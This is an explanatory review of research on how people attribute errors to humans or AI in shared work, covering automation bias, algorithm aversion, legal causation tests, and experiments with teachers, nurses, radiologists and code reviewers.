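# Misattributing errors between humans and AI in shared work and its oversight

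## What it means to attribute an error to a person or to AI

A great deal of office, medical and technical work now passes through both a person and an AI system before anyone relies on it. The AI may write a first draft for a person to correct, or a person may write something for the AI to revise. If the result is wrong, somebody usually has to decide where the error came from, because the fix depends on its source. *Misattribution* means recording or believing that an error came from the AI when it came from a person, or the reverse. Most of the vocabulary comes from psychology and law. Psychologists have studied how people over-trust and under-trust machines since the 1990s, and lawyers have argued for far longer about how to pick one cause out of several. Neither field developed to study how people attribute errors in work shared between a person and an AI.

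Suppose an AI system drafts a figure for a department's travel spending, a clerk edits the draft, and a manager approves it. The finance office receives a figure of £540,000, but the correct figure is £450,000. The company freezes travel for any department that spends more than £500,000, so it freezes this department's travel until further notice.

*Making* an error means introducing it. The AI may have swapped two digits when it read the ledger, or it may have written £450,000 and the clerk mistyped the number while moving a sentence. *Missing* an error means failing to catch it. The manager missed this one in either case, and the clerk missed it too if the AI made it. *Being blamed* for an error means being held responsible for it by others. The finance director can blame the clerk, the manager, the AI or whoever bought it without finding out who swapped the digits. Everyday talk doesn't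 keep these meanings separate. "Human error" may mean that the clerk typed the wrong number, or only that the clerk didn't notice the AI's mistake.

An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* explains that causing harm is neither necessary nor sufficient for legal responsibility. An employer may have to pay for harm an employee caused, and a person who causes harm owes nothing unless the law treats the conduct as unlawful or as a source of liability. Only human beings and bodies such as companies and states can bear legal responsibility. So establishing that an AI made an error does not settle who must pay for it. Madeleine Elish's term *moral crumple zone* describes one possible outcome, in which a human operator takes the blame for a system they had little control over.

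### Four outcomes, and a fifth kind of error

Leave blame aside and ask only whether an investigator names the right maker. With one AI and one clerk there are four possibilities.

| Who made the error | Investigator names the AI | Investigator names the clerk |
|---|---|---|
| The AI misread the ledger | AI error called AI (correct) | AI error called human (misattribution) |
| The clerk mistyped the figure | Human error called AI (misattribution) | Human error called human (correct) |

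The two misattributions cause different harm. A manager who blames a clerk for the AI's error will retrain the clerk and leave the software that reads the ledgers unchanged. If she blames the AI for the clerk's error, she may drop a tool that worked, and the clerk will keep mistyping. Records with many of these mistakes will also misstate how often the clerk and the AI each make errors.

Some errors fit none of the four cells. Suppose the AI correctly adds up £540,000 of bookings before refunds and labels the sum "total". The clerk copies it into a line headed "net of refunds", the figure the finance office wants. The AI could have warned the clerk by labelling the sum "before refunds", and the clerk could have asked what "total" meant and then subtracted the £90,000 of refunds. The error lies in the handover between them, so an investigator whose form has a single box for the cause can record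 only part of it.

### Trusting the machine too much, and too little

Which misattribution is likelier should depend in part on whether people lean toward trusting automated systems or distrusting them. Experiments have found both.

In a 1997 review of research on automation, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished *misuse*, which is overreliance on automation, from *disuse*, the neglect of automation that could have helped. They traced disuse largely to false alarms, and to designers who set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the fault is. Suppose a fault occurs in one check out of a thousand, and a detector catches every fault but also goes off in 1% of fault-free checks. It will produce about ten false alarms for each true one. An operator who learns to ignore that detector is responding sensibly to nearly all the alarms he has seen.

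*Automation bias* is one result of overreliance. It means accepting a machine's output, or failing to act because the machine gave no prompt, when the available evidence shows that the machine is wrong. In *Automation*, a report on research for NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka described an early test. In a simple flight simulation, eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told these students that the aid could err and that the gauges never did. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction six times.

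Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six (3%). Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), although accurate instruments on the same screen contradicted them. The percentages appear in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), which describes the version that Skitka and two colleagues published in 1999.

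The comparison on missed events is the stronger half of the experiment because neither group received a prompt for those six events, so only the presence of the aid differed. The wrong instructions have no such baseline because students without the aid never received them. The aid was still useful, since students who used it responded correctly to about 89% of events, compared with 84% for the others. They followed it even though they thought it was only around 81% reliable, when it was actually 94% reliable.

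The manager in the clerk's case may not be an effective safeguard. In a second experiment, Skitka tested 48 students working alone and 48 pairs, and neither a second crew member nor an instruction to verify the aid's recommendations made a detectable difference to either kind of error. Telling people about the bias beforehand reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not change the number of events they missed.

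*Algorithm aversion* is the opposite tendency, to reject or distrust an algorithm more than a person with the same record, especially after seeing the algorithm err. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named it in *Algorithm Aversion*. In the first of their five studies, 361 people played admissions officers and forecast how well real business-school applicants had later done. Before the paid round, some watched a statistical model make 15 forecasts and saw how each turned out. Others saw results for their own forecasts, for both, or for neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their bonus.

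People who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it. On a five-point scale, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 among those who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Seeing their own forecasts miss did not significantly lower people's confidence in themselves, even though they missed by more than the model did. Across the five studies, 83% of the participants who saw both forecasters saw the model do better, yet as a group they still tended to avoid it. People also avoided the model when the human alternative was a stranger, so vanity can't fully explain the result.

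In shared work, the two tendencies could lead people to misattribute errors in opposite directions. A manager with a strong automation bias lets the AI's £540,000 through and may suspect the clerk first when the freeze comes. A manager who once caught the AI swapping digits may suspect it next time and blame it for the clerk's typing error. Both predictions are extrapolated from studies in which students flew a symbol around a screen or bet on forecasts. The students were not asked who was at fault for any error.

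### How one person can show both

*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001) drew on research that had found operators often showing both of these seemingly opposite tendencies. One reason is that distrust can develop later. In studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants who had not yet seen the model perform were more confident in it than in the human forecaster, and the distrust came after they had seen it perform. Errors that a clerk never notices will not lower his trust in an AI, so he could approve its figures unchecked for months and then turn against it after one conspicuous error.

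*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025) argues that people judge an AI by what is hard for humans, so they take failure on an easy task as strong evidence against it and success on a hard task as proof of general ability. The paper tested this with school mathematics problems, on which the success of ChatGPT 3.5, now an old model, did not correlate with human difficulty. In one experiment, the AI got 66% of both the easy and the hard problems right, while humans got 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones right. After 60 rounds of choosing and seeing the results, 34% of participants who dealt with a humanlike version of the AI delegated every problem to it, including those that humans did better. In a separate experiment, parents read equally useless answers from a parenting chatbot. When the answers were also unreasonable by human standards, 39% of parents later chose a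 link to the chatbot, compared with 49% when the misunderstanding was more natural. Judging the AI by human standards therefore led people to rely on it too much in the first experiment and too little in the second.

Distrust of an AI on one task can also affect whether people use it for another. Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024), in *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, had 611 people predict the water needs of two imaginary crops, one with a helpful rule of thumb and one without. When the AI was best on the easy crop but erred systematically on the hard one, people delegated fewer of the easy predictions to it too. When it erred on the easy crop, they could become more willing to delegate the hard one. In both cases, the AI's record on one crop should not have affected whether people used it for the other.

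*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) takes the stricter view that high automation bias necessitates low algorithm aversion, though someone with little automation bias need not be averse. That seems right for one system, one task and one moment, since a person can't accept all of a system's output and also reject some of it. It doesn't follow for a reviewer who works with the same AI all year on a dozen kinds of figure.

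### The but-for test

Trust affects whom people suspect, but the standard way to establish what caused a harm is the *but-for test*, in which one asks whether the harm would have happened if one named contribution had been absent or different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy currently describes it as by far the dominant explicit test of factual cause in Anglo-American criminal law and tort, the law of civil wrongs. If the AI wrote £450,000 and the clerk mistyped it, typing it correctly would have prevented the freeze, so the clerk's typing was a cause.

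The manager's approval also passes the test, because a check against the ledger would have prevented the freeze. In the refunds case, the AI's vague label, the clerk's failure to ask and the manager's signature all pass. When several failures were each necessary, the test identifies all of them without ranking them, so anyone who has to name only one party must choose on other grounds. Courts reduce the number of candidates partly by treating omissions differently from acts. Failing to prevent a harm usually brings no liability, even where prevention would have worked, unless the person had a particular duty, for instance because they had undertaken to prevent it. A manager whose job is to approve figures has presumably undertaken this, unlike a colleague who happened to glance at the draft.

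The but-for test fails when either error alone would have been enough to cause the outcome. Suppose the AI counts a £60,000 hotel bill twice, and the clerk separately adds £70,000 by mistyping an air fare. The report shows £580,000. Without the AI's error it would show £520,000, and without the clerk's it would show £510,000. Travel would be frozen in either case, so by the but-for test neither error caused the freeze. Law teachers illustrate the problem with two huntsmen who shoot the same person at the same moment, since hardly anyone accepts that neither of them killed him.

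One repair, which the older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry sets out, is the NESS test, which counts something as a cause if it is a "necessary element of a sufficient set" of conditions. The true spending, the £500,000 limit and the AI's extra £60,000 are together enough for a freeze, and without the £60,000 they are not. The AI's error is therefore a cause, and by the same reasoning so is the clerk's. Critics reply that the test depends on reliable generalisations about what leads to what, which exist for physical processes but hardly for human decisions. This objection is weak for a spending limit but stronger when the question is whether a manager would have approved a different draft.

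With AI in particular, it is also hard to decide what to imagine in its place. The freeze would not have happened if the AI had given the right figure, but if there had been no AI, the clerk would have typed the whole report himself and might have made mistakes of his own.

### What a study has to measure

Most experiments on trust in AI end before anyone attributes an error to the person or the system. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), on AI advice in pathology, discusses a common measure of automation bias, which counts the cases in which a person first judges correctly and then defers to wrong output from the system. This measure is clean because the person demonstrably had the right answer. But it records only that the system made an error and the person accepted it. If asked afterwards, the same person might immediately attribute the error to the system.

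The randomised experiment with 2,784 participants that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites has the same limit. Participants checking suggestions labelled as an AI's were less likely to correct wrong ones when correcting them took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. Because the suggestions were labelled, someone who left a wrong one uncorrected to save effort need not have been mistaken about where it came from.

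The same behaviour can also come from opposite beliefs. In a simulator trial that Aviation Today recounts, virtually all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message, then said on a questionnaire that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire. They may have trusted the computer. The magazine suggests that a pilot in that situation may instead doubt himself, and assume that he has fallen behind events before he suspects a fault in the machine. He would then be misattributing the machine's error to himself, but a count of engine shutdowns can't distinguish this from trust in the computer.

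To show misattribution, researchers have to know who made each error, make sure the participant is aware of the error, and ask who made it. They need errors by both people and AI, because a participant who always answers "the AI" will look accurate if every error came from the AI. They should also allow the answer "both". They have to ask about blame separately, since a manager may know that the AI swapped two digits and still hold the clerk responsible for not checking.

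Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Memory Gap*, used a similar design, but tested memory for ideas instead of errors. They had 184 people come up with solutions to problems and write a sentence about each, sometimes alone and sometimes with a chatbot. A week later, the participants saw their sentences mixed with unfamiliar ones. For each sentence, they said whether they had worked on it and, if so, whether the idea and the sentence had come from themselves or from work with the AI. This let the researchers distinguish forgetting an item from misremembering its source.

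Participants had the most trouble identifying the source of mixed work. When the idea came from the AI and the person wrote the sentence, the odds of correctly naming the idea's source were 95% lower than for work done entirely alone. This figure describes odds rather than the share of correct answers, so if nine in ten answers were right for unaided work, about three in ten would be right for mixed work. Participants also overrated their own accuracy. A clerk who edits an AI's draft is doing this kind of mixed work, and Zindulka and colleagues suggest that a user might find a mistake the AI made and remember it as their own.

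## Teachers and nurses checking AI mistakes

A manager who misses an AI's error might have missed the same error from a colleague. Researchers can test this by showing reviewers identical wrong work and changing only who they are told produced it. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports such a test with 1,339 working teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student's exercise in the subject they teach, already marked 5 out of 10. Some read that a colleague had given the mark, and others read that an AI grading system had.

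The mark was always wrong. The exercise had five parts, and a checklist showed which ones the student had answered correctly. In the harsh version the student had four right, so the fair mark was 8. In the lenient version the student had one right, so the fair mark was 2. Each teacher saw one label and one version, chosen at random by a computer, and entered the mark they thought the work deserved.

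Teachers did not have to work out who made the error because it was labelled, so the experiment measures whether they miss more of an error when they believe an AI made it. This still matters for attribution because the final mark is the teacher's. If a teacher lets an AI's 5 stand, the school's records may later show only that the teacher marked too harshly.

### How far the label moved the marks

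Goulas and colleagues measured accuracy by the *grading fairness gap*, the absolute difference between the teacher's mark and the fair mark. If the fair mark is 8 and a teacher with the harsh version raises the 5 to 6.5, the gap falls from 3 to 1.5. A teacher who overshoots to 9.5 also has a gap of 1.5, but the results held when the researchers kept the sign of the difference and when they dropped the overshoots.

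| Average gap, in points | Colleague label | AI label | Plain difference | Adjusted for field and county | Adjusted for teacher characteristics too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh mark (fair mark 8) | 1.384 | 1.584 | 0.200 | 0.264 | 0.300 |
| Lenient mark (fair mark 2) | 1.930 | 1.813 | −0.117 | −0.116 | −0.108 |

Teachers ended up further from the fair mark if they believed a harsh mark had come from an AI. When the mark was lenient, labelling it as an AI's made no statistically detectable difference.

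The paper's headline result is that the AI label made the harsh gap 22% larger. Subtracting the two averages gives 0.200 points, which is only 14% of 1.384. The 22% comes from the estimate in the last column, which is 0.300 in the table and 0.302 in the paper's text. That regression compares teachers in the same county and subject field, and adjusts for characteristics such as age, education, experience and how strictly they marked a practice exercise. The paper also gives an estimate "without controls" of 0.264, or 19%, but it still adjusts for field and county.

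Adjusting is legitimate because random assignment makes two groups alike only on average, and in a single experiment one group may happen to contain more teachers from counties where people mark strictly. But the 95% confidence interval around 0.300 runs from about 0.10 to 0.50, which easily includes 0.200. The data support a modest effect of the AI label much better than the specific number 22.

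In the harsh version, the average gap implies that teachers removed a little over half of the error when the score was labelled as a colleague's and a little under half when it was labelled as an AI's. If every teacher had either left the 5 alone or corrected it to 8, 46% would have left it for a colleague and 53% for an AI. But some marks fell in between, so we can't work out from the average how many teachers left the 5 untouched. The paper's claim that teachers let the AI's harsh score stand "notably more often" therefore goes slightly beyond what was measured.

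The lenient version showed no clear effect, but its confidence interval, from −0.63 to 0.41, does not rule out an effect as large as the one in the harsh version. The intervals for the two versions overlap, so the claim that the direction of the error matters rests on a further regression that combines both versions. Goulas and colleagues report a significant difference between the versions in that regression.

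That claim matters because the label's effect nearly disappears without the split between harsh and lenient versions. Averaged over both versions, the AI and colleague labels differ by only about 0.04 points. *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations* (Goulas and Megalokonomou, 2024), the public record of the preregistration, describes a plan for 600 participants in two groups, one for each label, and does not mention harsh and lenient versions. The registry also holds information that is not public, so the split may appear there. Until someone repeats the experiment, the result for the harsh version deserves more caution than its p-value of 0.003 suggests.

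### Low ratings, more deference

After entering their marks, the teachers rated the original grader's ability, intent, fairness, responsibility and grasp of the work, each from −5 to +5. They rated the AI well below the colleague, with a gap that reached about two points on some scales in the lenient version and was smaller in the harsh one. Asked about AI grading in general, they were on average slightly unwilling to let an AI grade (−1.03) and slightly inclined to think it unethical (−1.33). Yet they followed the AI's harsh mark more closely than a colleague's.

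"Distrust didn't make them more vigilant," Megalokonomou told the news site PsyPost (Dolan, 2026, *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*). In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, she attributes this to people reading strictness from an AI as competence. This would fit the smaller gap in perceived ability between the AI and the colleague when the mark was harsh. But if teachers thought the colleague more able in both versions, they had a reason to defer to the colleague. Perceived ability can explain why they accepted the AI's harsh mark more readily than its lenient one, but not why they accepted it more readily than the identical mark from a person.

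The paper tries to settle the matter with a *mediation analysis*, which splits an effect into a part that runs through some intermediate belief and a part that doesn't. The part that runs through perceived ability is the product of two links:

indirect effect = (change in perceived ability due to the AI label) × (change in the gap per point of perceived ability)

In the harsh version this product was +0.218. Goulas and colleagues interpret it to mean that the AI label raised perceived competence, which in turn widened the gap. But they also report that teachers rated the human grader as more able in both versions. If so, the first link, from the AI label to perceived competence, is negative, and the second must also be negative for the product to be positive. Teachers who thought the grader able would then have ended up closer to the fair mark, which is the opposite of deferring to competence.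 The main mediation table gives only the products, so it can't show which account is right. Adjusting for teacher characteristics might have reversed the sign of the first link, but that would be surprising in a randomised experiment.

The percentages in this analysis are also shaky. The paper divides 0.218 by the total effect of 0.300 to attribute 73% of the effect to perceived ability, and it attributes about 47% to perceived responsibility. Silicon Canals, a website that published a close reading of the paper, points out that such shares can add up to more than 100% because the two paths overlap. The direct and indirect effects for each rating also add up to about 0.34 instead of 0.300. Dividing by 0.34 would reduce the shares to about 64% and 42%.

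Even with consistent arithmetic, the mediation results would be hard to interpret because teachers rated the grader after marking. Goulas and colleagues chose this order so that questions about the grader couldn't influence the marking, and they call the mediation results suggestive. But as Silicon Canals notes, teachers who accepted the original mark may then rate the grader more favourably to justify their own decision. If the result holds up, the random assignment shows that the label changed the harsh marks, but not why. To find out, researchers would have to vary the supposed cause directly, for instance by giving some teachers an AI grader with a good track record and others one with a bad record, as Goulas and colleagues propose.

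Other professionals show a similar split between opinion and behaviour, though I would have guessed that a low opinion of an adviser protects people from its errors.

 

In *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), 138 radiologists and 127 other physicians read chest X-rays alongside diagnostic advice. Human experts wrote all the advice, but some of it was labelled as coming from an AI. The radiologists rated the AI-labelled advice as worse, but the label did not significantly affect their diagnostic accuracy. Each physician received wrong advice on two of eight cases, and 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians misdiagnosed both.

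Among the Greek teachers, the extra gap for harsh AI marks was largest for humanities specialists (0.533 points). It was also significant for teachers with high self-reported technological literacy (0.486), those under 51 (0.463) and those with a master's or doctoral degree (0.442). It was small and not statistically significant among science and mathematics teachers, and among older, less educated and less tech-confident ones. Familiarity with technology therefore gave no visible protection. But these results don't establish that young or tech-confident teachers are worse checkers, because some of the confidence intervals overlap, and an effect can be significant in one group and not in another without the groups differing significantly.

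### Nursing students and a warning tool

The marking task was deliberately easy, and a wrong mark in the seven-minute online survey harmed nobody. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University tested a harder judgement, whether a patient was heading for an emergency. Their paper, *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, appeared in npj Digital Medicine on 18 June 2025 (Ohio State University, *Data Science Spotlight*, 2025).

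In the study, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases that included vital signs, laboratory results and demographic details. Some cases came with no AI help, while others came with an AI's estimate of the percentage chance that the patient would need emergency care, AI annotations pointing to relevant data, or both. Participants rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10. They did well if they gave high ratings to patients who went on to have an emergency and low ratings to those who didn't.

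AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) reports that participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when its predictions were most misleading.

A loss can exceed 100% because the percentage compares the change in participants' concern with how well they distinguished emergencies from other cases without AI. It doesn't mean that nurses made twice as many errors. Suppose that, without AI, participants rated their concern at an average of 7 for emergency patients and 4 for the others, a gap of three points. If a misleading prediction lowers their concern for an emergency patient from 7 to 4, the loss is 100%, and the patient gets the level of concern usually given to someone who is stable. A 120% loss would lower the rating to 3.4.

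On this scale, the worst losses were larger than the best gains. If we take the midpoint of each range, a tool that always performed either at its best or at its worst would have to be at its best about 64% of the time to break even. Real tools mostly fall between these extremes, and the researchers would object to the averaging because many small improvements can hide a rare failure that kills someone.

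Participants easily handled some cases on their own that the algorithm got wrong, but they got those cases wrong too when they saw its misleading prediction. Annotations showing the relevant data did little to help. On their own, they had a weaker effect in the same direction, and adding them to a prediction made no significant difference, even when the data contradicted the prediction. Rayo says in Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) that the prediction, a solid red bar, "swept everything else away".

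Twelve licensed nurses are too few to show whether long experience helps. An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, provides better evidence. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Experience helped a good deal, but even very experienced readers did much worse when the suggestion was wrong. Their share of correct ratings fell from 82% to 46%, compared with a fall from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers.

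### Anchoring on any suggestion

Wrong predictions did harm in the nursing study, but we can't tell whether this was because they came from an AI, since no participant saw the same prediction from a person. A senior nurse's wrong estimate might have been just as damaging. People tend to give too much weight to the first piece of information they receive, which psychologists call *anchoring*, and a suggestion can have this effect whether it comes from a person or an AI.

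When someone gives an estimate both before and after receiving advice, researchers can measure the pull directly. *Stuck on Suggestions*, the pathology study, sets out a common measure:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates that 40% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, the AI suggests 60%, and the pathologist settles on 50%, the AI's estimate has a weight of 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5. In that study, 28 pathology experts gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own first estimate. But all the advice came from an AI, so the result doesn't separate anchoring from any special deference to machines.

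Separating the effect of a wrong suggestion from the effect of its AI label takes three groups who do the same task. Let *N* be the average error with no suggestion, *C* the average error with a wrong suggestion from a colleague, and *A* the average error with the same wrong suggestion from an AI. Then *C* − *N* is the effect of the suggestion itself, *A* − *C* is the effect of the AI label, and *A* − *N* is the combined effect. The Greek experiment measured *A* and *C*, and the nursing study measured *A* and *N*. Their results can't be combined to separate the two effects, because the studies share neither a task nor a scale.

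Without a group of teachers who saw no suggested mark, we can't tell how much of the teachers' error came from the suggestion. Under the colleague label, their marks were 1.384 points from the fair mark in the harsh version, although the checklist gave them the answer. If teachers with no suggested mark would have been 0.4 points off, a number invented for illustration, the suggestion would account for about one point of error and the AI label for 0.2. Some of the gap may also reflect teachers' marking preferences. Silicon Canals suggests that a general tendency to mark generously would bring marks closer to 8 in the harsh version and keep them away from 2 in the lenient one, which would help explain why the lenient gaps were larger.

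*Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* (Cecil, Lermer and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which 370 students and 242 human-resources employees judged whether job applicants met a list of criteria. Some participants had no advice, some had advice from a colleague named Julia Schmid, and some had advice from software called AI-Hire. A quarter of the advice was wrong. Both students and employees were 68% accurate without advice. When the advice was wrong, accuracy was 58% among students and 56% among employees.

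Whether the advice was labelled as coming from a colleague or from software mattered far less. Across correct and incorrect advice, students scored 70% with the colleague and 67% with the software, and the difference was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for characteristics such as attitudes to AI. Employees scored 67% with the colleague and 68% with the software. People who followed wrong advice rated it about as highly as people who followed correct advice, which suggests they hadn't noticed it was wrong.

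A smaller experiment supports the same conclusion. In *World of ScoreCraft*, Holm, Óskarsson and colleagues (2025) had 16 sleep technologists classify stretches of a night's recording into sleep stages, with and without suggestions. All the suggestions came from one human technologist's scoring, with some deliberately altered, but a picture of a scientist or a robot labelled each one as human or AI. Wrong suggestions reduced accuracy, and the label had no significant effect. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a difference as small as the one among the Greek teachers.

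Experiments of this kind, including those on code, have to keep the work the same while changing the label, but the same mistake may be more surprising from one source than from the other. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), which studies how people revise their beliefs after AI advice, argues that a human adviser chosen to resemble an AI isn't a typical human adviser. A Greek teacher may find it odd that a colleague gave 5 out of 10 to work with four of five parts correct, and change the grade for that reason. Goulas and colleagues checked with a focus group that the errors were plausible for a person, and with ChatGPT that they resembled an AI's. These checks make the comparison fairer, but they can't remove the difference in how surprising the mistake is.

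The experiments give much stronger evidence that wrong suggestions sway people than that an AI label sways them further. The Greek result could still be right, because the hiring study's main analysis combined wrong advice to reject suitable applicants with wrong advice to accept unsuitable ones. If people defer more to an AI only when its advice is harsh, that average would hide much of the difference.

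The Greek team's two later trials can measure how far an AI moves teachers' marks, but neither includes a colleague who gives the same advice. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025), in *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, planned to compare teachers who get no AI suggestion with teachers who get one, with or without an explanation. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali (2026), in *Teacher Biases and AI*, planned a group without AI and groups with different AI assistants, including one designed to be harsh.

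## Code reviewers told that a person or an AI wrote the code

In code review, a programmer reads a proposed change to a program and approves it, rejects it or asks for corrections before it takes effect. The change usually arrives as a *pull request*, a request to merge a set of edits into the program.

Researchers can plant a bug at a known line, show the same code to hundreds of working reviewers, and vary only the *provenance label*, a statement that a person or an AI wrote it. Few have counted how many reviewers found the bug. Some measured reviewers' ratings of the code or its author, and others measured how long reviewers looked at the code. Neither measure shows whether reviewers missed the bug, because a reviewer can dislike the code, look at it for a long time and still approve it. Researchers can measure missed errors only by counting the defects that reviewers found or how often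 they approved changes known to be wrong.

### Machine labels before and after Copilot

The first of these experiments predates today's AI coding tools. In *Biases and Differences in Code Review using Medical Imaging and Eye-Tracking*, Huang, Leach and colleagues (2020) had 37 computer science students judge 60 real pull requests while in a brain scanner. Each pull request appeared beside a photograph of a man, a photograph of a woman or a computer avatar representing an automated repair tool, which writes bug fixes without human help. Students had 25 seconds to accept or reject each change, and different students saw the same change under different labels.

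The reviewers accepted 78.0% of the changes with the machine label, 79.7% of those with a man's photograph and 84.4% of those with a woman's. Huang and colleagues report that people were on average 4% less likely to accept machine-labelled work. That figure compares the machine label with the average of the two human labels, so most of the difference comes from the high acceptance rate for women. The acceptance rate for the machine label was only 1.65 percentage points lower than the rate for men. With about 574 decisions under each label, a gap that small could easily arise by chance.

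After the scan, the students acknowledged a bias against machines roughly three times as large as their acknowledged gender bias. This self-assessment poorly matched their decisions, which differed more between the man's and the woman's photographs than between the man's photograph and the avatar.

This experiment measured acceptance and response time, but its acceptance rates don't separate good changes from bad ones. A student who rejected the machine's work may therefore have caught a bug or turned down a sound fix.

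In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) came closer to counting defects. They gave GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that writes code from a description or from the surrounding lines, prompts that they knew would lead to errors. One function set the colour of a lion's feathers instead of its fur. The 28 participants, mostly students, had to check and repair Copilot's code for three small programs, with 20 minutes for each. Half of them knew that Copilot had written the code, and the other half were told nothing about its source.

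Participants who were told that an AI had written the code did better at checking and repairing it. Those in the other group often failed to recognise that the code was AI-written. The informed group also searched more, asked Copilot for help more often and reported a heavier mental workload. In the Greek grading experiment, by contrast, the AI label left teachers further from the right answer when the marks were harsh.

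Each group had only 14 people, so the result needs repeating. The experiment also compared participants who were told that an AI wrote the code with participants who were told nothing about its author, and nobody was told that a person wrote it. Learning anything unusual about the code may make participants more alert, so telling them that a new trainee wrote it might have had the same effect. The experiment gives some reason to tell people when code comes from an AI, but it can't show that they check an AI's code more carefully than a colleague's.

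### Marking down the author

Most recent work has measured ratings. Phyliss Jia Gai, Jiayi Hou and Yanping Tu studied a large Chinese technology company that had installed an AI coding assistant on every engineer's computer. After a year, only 41% of the engineers had tried it. The researchers suspected that engineers avoided the tool because colleagues would think less of them for using it, so they ran an experiment to test this.

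*Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools* (Çıtak, 2025) describes an experiment in which 1,026 participants reviewed identical snippets of Python code. They read that a male or female engineer had written the code, either with or without AI assistance. On an 11-point scale, their average rating of the engineer's competence was 9% lower when they read that the engineer had used AI (6.18, compared with 6.80). Their average rating of the work itself fell from 7.02 to 6.90, a difference that was not statistically significant.

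The penalty came from reviewers who did not use the AI tool themselves. They took 0.90 points off an engineer who had used it, while reviewers who did use it took off no significant amount. Women also lost more for using AI than men did, 0.83 points compared with 0.41. In an interview for HR Reporter's *‘Competence penalty’*, Gai says that male engineers' ratings stay the same when they use AI, but Çıtak's figures show a penalty for men about half the size of that for women.

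Participants also estimated how much of the AI-assisted work the engineer had contributed. They credited male engineers with 40% and female engineers with 35%, although the code was identical. So how reviewers divide shared work between a person and an AI can depend on who the person is. Participants were dividing credit, though, and were not asked who had introduced a bug.

#### The same test where almost everyone uses AI

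If the penalty comes from people who don't use AI, it should shrink as more of them start, but researchers disagree about whether it will. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) cites thirteen experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, on tasks from analytics to creative writing, in which people trusted someone less after learning that person had used AI. The effect was weaker but still present among evaluators who liked technology, and Schilke and Reimann expect it to persist.

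Butler and colleagues tested the two predictions at Microsoft. In late 2025, 447 software engineers each reviewed the same four snippets, for a total of 1,788 reviews. A commit message, the programmer's short description of a change, stated either that AI had helped generate the code or that no AI had been involved. The fictional author was either a Level 1 engineer, the most junior grade, or a principal engineer. A computer assigned these labels to the snippets at random.

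The AI label had no detectable effect on any outcome. Engineers gave similar ratings to the code and to the author's competence and diligence, were as likely to recommend hiring the author, and left about as many comments. However, reviewers rated identical code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when they thought a junior engineer had written it, and they rated the author's competence about 0.18 standard deviations lower. This gap in perceived competence was similar among senior and junior reviewers, so senior engineers were not simply favouring their own rank.

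This looks like a contradiction of the Chinese result, but the two fit together well. Measured in standard deviations, Gai's team found a penalty of 0.46 among reviewers who did not use AI and 0.02 among those who did. At Microsoft, only 2.2% of participants said they never used AI to generate code. If the Chinese figures carried over, the average penalty there would be

(0.978 × 0.02) + (0.022 × 0.46) ≈ 0.03 standard deviations,

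which is far too small for the Microsoft experiment to detect. The calculation assumes that using AI is what removes the penalty. But engineers choose whether to adopt a tool, and those who adopt it early may have thought well of AI users beforehand.

#### Did the reviewers notice?

The Microsoft result could also be explained by engineers not noticing the label, as many may not have. It was one sentence in the commit message, with no icon or highlighting, and Butler and colleagues did not ask each participant whether they had seen it. Their evidence comes from optional written feedback, in which reviewers mentioned AI in 28 of 238 responses on code with the AI label and in 7 of 236 responses on the rest. Some reviewers noticed the label, but others may have read it without writing about it, so these counts don't show how many noticed.

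It's possible to work out how much this matters. If people who miss a label are unaffected by it, then

observed effect = share who noticed × effect on those who noticed.

On the scale that Butler and colleagues use, the effect from the Chinese company would be about −0.28. They estimated the effect of the AI label at −0.034, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.130 to +0.061. The largest penalty inside that interval, 0.130, is 46% of 0.28. If at least half of the reviewers took in the label, the experiment is good evidence against a penalty as large as the Chinese company's, but if only a third did, a penalty that large could have affected all of them without being detected.

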